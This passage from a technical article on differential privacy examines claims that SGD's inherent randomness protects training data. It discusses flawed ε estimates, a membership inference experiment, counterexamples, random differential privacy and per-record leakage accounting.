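The abstract gives the lowest value as 6.3, dropping to 1.9 with measured distances, but the 6.3 is for the Forest Covertype task and the 1.9 is for the planes and birds task.

Some of the ε values based on the proven bound are too low even under the study's own assumptions. The Forest runs made 8,400 updates with batches of 50 on 378,783 records, or 1.11 passes, and the table uses this number as k in the bound. But a record that comes up early in the second pass has been used twice, so the bound should use k = 2. This raises the bound to 0.113 and ε to about 11. For MNIST, where ε is too large for the classical formula, Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about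 140 instead of 73.8.

The proven bound was also looser than it looks. Each variant fills the place of its missing record with a spare one, so two variants that lack different records differ in two positions. Their batches therefore differ twice per pass, and the proven bound for such a pair is twice the distance in the table.

An earlier workshop version, *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of SGD*, reported ε values of 3.95 to 23.10 from the bound and 1.25 to 4.22 from measured distances. It proposed adding only as much noise as SGD's own randomness did not supply. With the later figures from measured distances for planes and birds, and a target ε of 2, this method would add no noise. The latest version, from 2022, drops the proposal, and Hyland and Tople write there that their results do not show that SGD's own noise is sufficient for privacy.

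### Attacks on a neural network

The networks' weights were clearly not Gaussian, and some had several separate peaks, so Hyland and Tople used membership inference instead. They trained a convolutional network with 82,554 parameters on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. They set this threshold either on the attacked model itself or on a model trained with a different seed, and averaged over at least 1,000 attacks:

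| Updates | Attack accuracy, same seed | Estimated ε, same seed | Reduction in ε with a different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.6% | 0.106 | 0.0004 |
| 4,000 | 59.1% | 0.368 | 0.0016 |
| 8,000 | 65.9% | 0.661 | 0.0029 |

All three reductions are statistically significant, but even the largest is less than half a percent of the estimated ε.

The experiment is also a weak test of how much a secret seed protects privacy, because the attacker hardly uses the seed. Someone who knew the seed and all the other records could identify the missing one by rerunning the training, as described earlier. The estimated values of ε are lower bounds from one simple attack, so 0.661 does not mean that the network is fairly private.

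### Why the measured values are no guarantee

Differential privacy must also hold for datasets that nobody tested. On Forest Covertype, Hyland and Tople tested an average of 36 variants per seed, out of hundreds of thousands of possible omissions, and all of them came from the same benchmark. They acknowledge that they probably underestimate the sensitivity.

Two datasets that differ in one record can produce runs about twice as far apart as the largest measured distance, 0.030. Suppose the settings are those for planes and birds, with 64 features, η = 0.5 and batches of 32. One record has the value 1 for a feature that is 0 in every other record, and 0 for all its other features. Its label is +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other. Each visit to the record moves that feature's weight about 0.008 up in one run and 0.008 down in the other, so after four visits the runs are about 0.062 apart.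 Noise scaled to 0.030 would give this pair an ε about twice the stated one.

#### The seed's variation is not Gaussian noise

The Gaussian assumption is also unsafe for logistic regression. Tests on 800 seeds per dataset found no significant departure from a Gaussian distribution. But the values of δ in the table of estimates are around 10⁻⁸ or smaller, and 800 runs are far too few to measure how often such rare events occur.

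In the example with the unusual feature, the training software drew each starting weight uniformly between about −0.30 and 0.30. No other record changes this feature's weight, so its final distribution is still nearly uniform, with sharp ends. In about 8% of runs on the first dataset, the weight ends up higher than it can on the second. An attacker who sees such a value knows which dataset was used, so no guarantee with δ below about 0.08 can hold. Yet the Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 2 at δ ≈ 10⁻⁸ for this weight.

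Hyland and Tople also assume that the weights vary independently, although they expect some correlation in practice. If two weights each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.99, their difference divided by √2 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A record that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount therefore gets a tenth of the protection that the individual standard deviations suggest.

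#### The amount of noise can reveal a record

Even if we could find the largest distance that any replacement causes in the actual private dataset, called its local sensitivity, noise scaled to it would still leak information. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) uses the median to show why. Suppose there are five records, each 0 or 1. If they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, no single replacement changes the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the program publishes exactly 0. If they are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, one replacement can change the median from 0 to 1, so the program adds noise. These two datasets are neighbours, and anyone who sees a value other than 0 knows that the program used the second one.

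Some methods use local sensitivity validly. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) replaces it with a smoothed version that also accounts for other datasets, giving less weight to those that differ from the private one in more records. The noise level then changes only slightly between neighbours. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) describes another method, propose-test-release, which proposes a limit on the local sensitivity and runs a differentially private test of whether that limit is adequate. Both methods need reliable information about datasets other than the private one. For SGD, that again requires a proof, because a sample of training runs cannot rule out a larger distance elsewhere.

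#### A weaker guarantee from sampling

*Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (Rubinstein and Aldà, 2017) turned the shortcut into a method with a proven but weaker privacy guarantee. The data holder chooses a distribution of records without looking at the private data, draws many pairs of neighbouring datasets from it, and trains on both datasets in each pair. The data holder then measures the distance between the two results for each pair and scales the noise to one of the largest distances. This gives random differential privacy, which requires the usual inequality to hold for all but a share γ of pairs drawn from the distribution.

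Reducing γ to the level usually required of δ takes a lot of training. If the program uses the largest of n measured distances, the chance that more than a share γ of all pairs have a larger distance is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. Keeping this chance below one in a million takes about 1,400 pairs for γ = 1% and about 14 million for γ = 10⁻⁶.

The chosen distribution also has to match the real one very closely. Rubinstein and Aldà prove that a mismatch increases γ by at most √((m + 1)τ/2), where τ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of a single record. With 60,000 records, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires τ below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. For a normally distributed feature, that means getting the mean right to within 0.00008 standard deviations. Even with a perfect match, the pairs left out may be the ones that contain unusual people, who are often harmed most by a loss of privacy.

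### SGD's own randomness gives no finite ε in general

Variation between seeds can be much larger than the effect of replacing one record and still not hide that effect. Hiding it depends on whether both datasets can produce the same models. If every seed gives a different model, and replacing the record shifts each one slightly, an attacker who can compute the possible models can still tell the datasets apart.

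Suppose training starts from a fixed point and only the order of the records is random. With m records and k passes, there are at most (m!)^k orders, so training can produce only finitely many models. For 60,000 records and one pass, the number of orders has about 260,000 digits, but even that many orders does not guarantee differential privacy. Let E be the set of models that training on dataset S can produce. If training on the neighbouring dataset S′ cannot produce any of them, E has probability 1 under S and 0 under S′, so differential privacy fails for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

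This happens with the loss ½(w − z)² when training starts at w = 0. If every record is 0, every gradient is 0 and the weight never moves. If one record is 1 instead and the step size is below 1, the final weight is above 0 whatever the order of the records. The attacker can tell the two cases apart just by checking whether the published weight is exactly 0.

Other datasets behave the same way. For this loss, the final weight is a sum of the records, each multiplied by a factor that depends on its position. For any given order of S and order of S′, at most one value of the replacement record makes the two final weights equal. There are finitely many pairs of orders, so all but finitely many replacement values leave S and S′ with no model in common. Rounding can make some results coincide, but the problem remains for the dataset of zeros.

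The finite-outputs argument doesn't apply when the starting point is random, but a random start still doesn't protect privacy in general. With a linear loss, the randomness of a Gaussian start would remain in the final model and act like output noise. With the loss ½(w − z)² and η = 0.1, 100 updates shrink the standard deviation from 1 to 0.000027. If 99 records are 0 and one is 1, that one record moves the final weight by at least six times the final standard deviation in 62 of its 100 possible positions in the training order. In the logistic regression experiments, the seed also mattered less as training approached the minimum.

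#### Gradient-free training

The random directions in gradient-free training make each update random even when the batch is fixed. In 2024, two research groups asked whether this randomness could replace added noise. One of them, Tang and colleagues, had found that membership inference was about as hard against gradient-free training without added noise as against ordinary private training with ε = 10.

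Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025) proved in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* that the randomness of the search directions cannot guarantee differential privacy by itself, even if only the last model is public. In their counterexample, the loss of model w on a record x is ‖x‖·‖w‖², and training starts at a fixed point other than 0. If all the records are 0, the loss is 0 everywhere, so every estimated slope is 0 and the program returns its starting point. If one record instead has length 1, the program returns exactly that point with probability 0, so no finite ε works for any δ below 1.

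They also studied Gaussian starting points, for estimators that compare the loss at two points. For a linear loss, the lower bound on ε grows as T^(4/3) until the boundary of the permitted region limits it. Each random step moves the relevant weight in the same direction, so the steps do not cancel out. For example, with 1,000 records, L = 1, η = 0.01 and a large enough region, 100,000 updates move the weight by about 1 under one dataset and not at all under the other. A starting standard deviation of 0.001 is about a thousandth of that difference, too small to hide it. Neither result applies to gradient-free methods that add independent noise to each update.

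### Why many records leak less than the worst case

Attacks on networks trained with DP-SGD often do much worse than the privacy guarantee allows. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) partly explains this by bounding the leakage for a particular record in a particular dataset. The bound compares training with and without that record, and it covers any attack on that pair of datasets.

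For a single update, standard accounting assumes that the record's gradient has the full clipping length C. If its actual length is g, the Rényi divergence for an update that includes the record is (g/C)² times the worst-case value. A gradient at a tenth of the clipping length therefore gives 1% of the worst-case divergence. Records that resemble many others tend to have short gradients later in training, because the model already fits them well.

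Adding up the updates is harder, because the gradient's length depends on the current model, which is random. Standard accounting takes the worst model at each update, even if training would almost never reach it. Thudi and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over training runs that gives much more weight to runs with high leakage. For a total divergence of order α, update t contributes at most

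(1/(p(α − 1))) · ln E[exp(p(αₜ − 1)Dₜ)],

where Dₜ is the divergence of order αₜ at that update. A large p brings this close to the worst case, while a small p makes the orders αₜ grow very quickly. With p = 3T, no order exceeds 2α once T is large. The orders are highest for early updates, where the bound can be worse than standard accounting.

They applied this to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an overall ε of 10. The estimated leakage per update fell during training, and for some CIFAR-10 images it ended orders of magnitude below the worst case. For some records the total ε was more than ten times lower. Correctly classified images leaked less on average than misclassified ones. For some MNIST images, training with less noise even reduced leakage, presumably because the model fitted them better and their gradients became shorter.

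The theorem is rigorous, but its averages have to be estimated by repeating the training, here about ten times. Thudi and colleagues argue that a constant number of runs is enough, but an exponent in their formula has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, requires more than 10¹⁰⁰ runs at these settings. Ten runs may still give a reasonable estimate, but they cannot rule out rare runs with much higher leakage.

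A low value also holds only for the dataset used to compute it. If someone removes the records similar to an image, that image may become an outlier with large gradients. Acting on the values can also leak data. Suppose a hospital drops the records with the highest estimated leakage before training. Whether it keeps patient A's record may then depend on whether the dataset includes a similar patient B, so the final model can reveal something about B. Thudi and colleagues say that an internal audit is safe if it does not affect what the data holder releases. Standard accounting still gives the ε for the dataset as a whole.

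### Using measurement to check a bound

If a measured distance exceeds a claimed bound, either the bound or the code is wrong, but no number of smaller distances can prove the bound correct. The same is true of audits of noisy training.

Such a test works better with a loss whose answer is known and the most extreme records allowed than with typical records. For example, two training runs can use the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩, the same starting weights and the same record order, and make k complete passes in equal batches of b. If one run uses a record of length 1 and the other uses its opposite in the same position, the two models should end exactly 2kη/b apart. A larger distance can mean that momentum was left on by mistake or that the final batch was smaller. For strongly convex losses, the mean-estimation test described earlier detects a bound wrongly divided by b.

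Measurements on public data can also show where a bound is loose, and sometimes the data holder can then prove a smaller one. Suppose most records in a similar public dataset have length below 0.3, while the proof allows lengths up to 1. The program can scale every longer private record down to length 0.3. For unpenalised logistic regression with no intercept, L is then 0.3 for every possible record, so the proven Δ and the noise both fall by 70%. The scaling somewhat distorts the few longer records.
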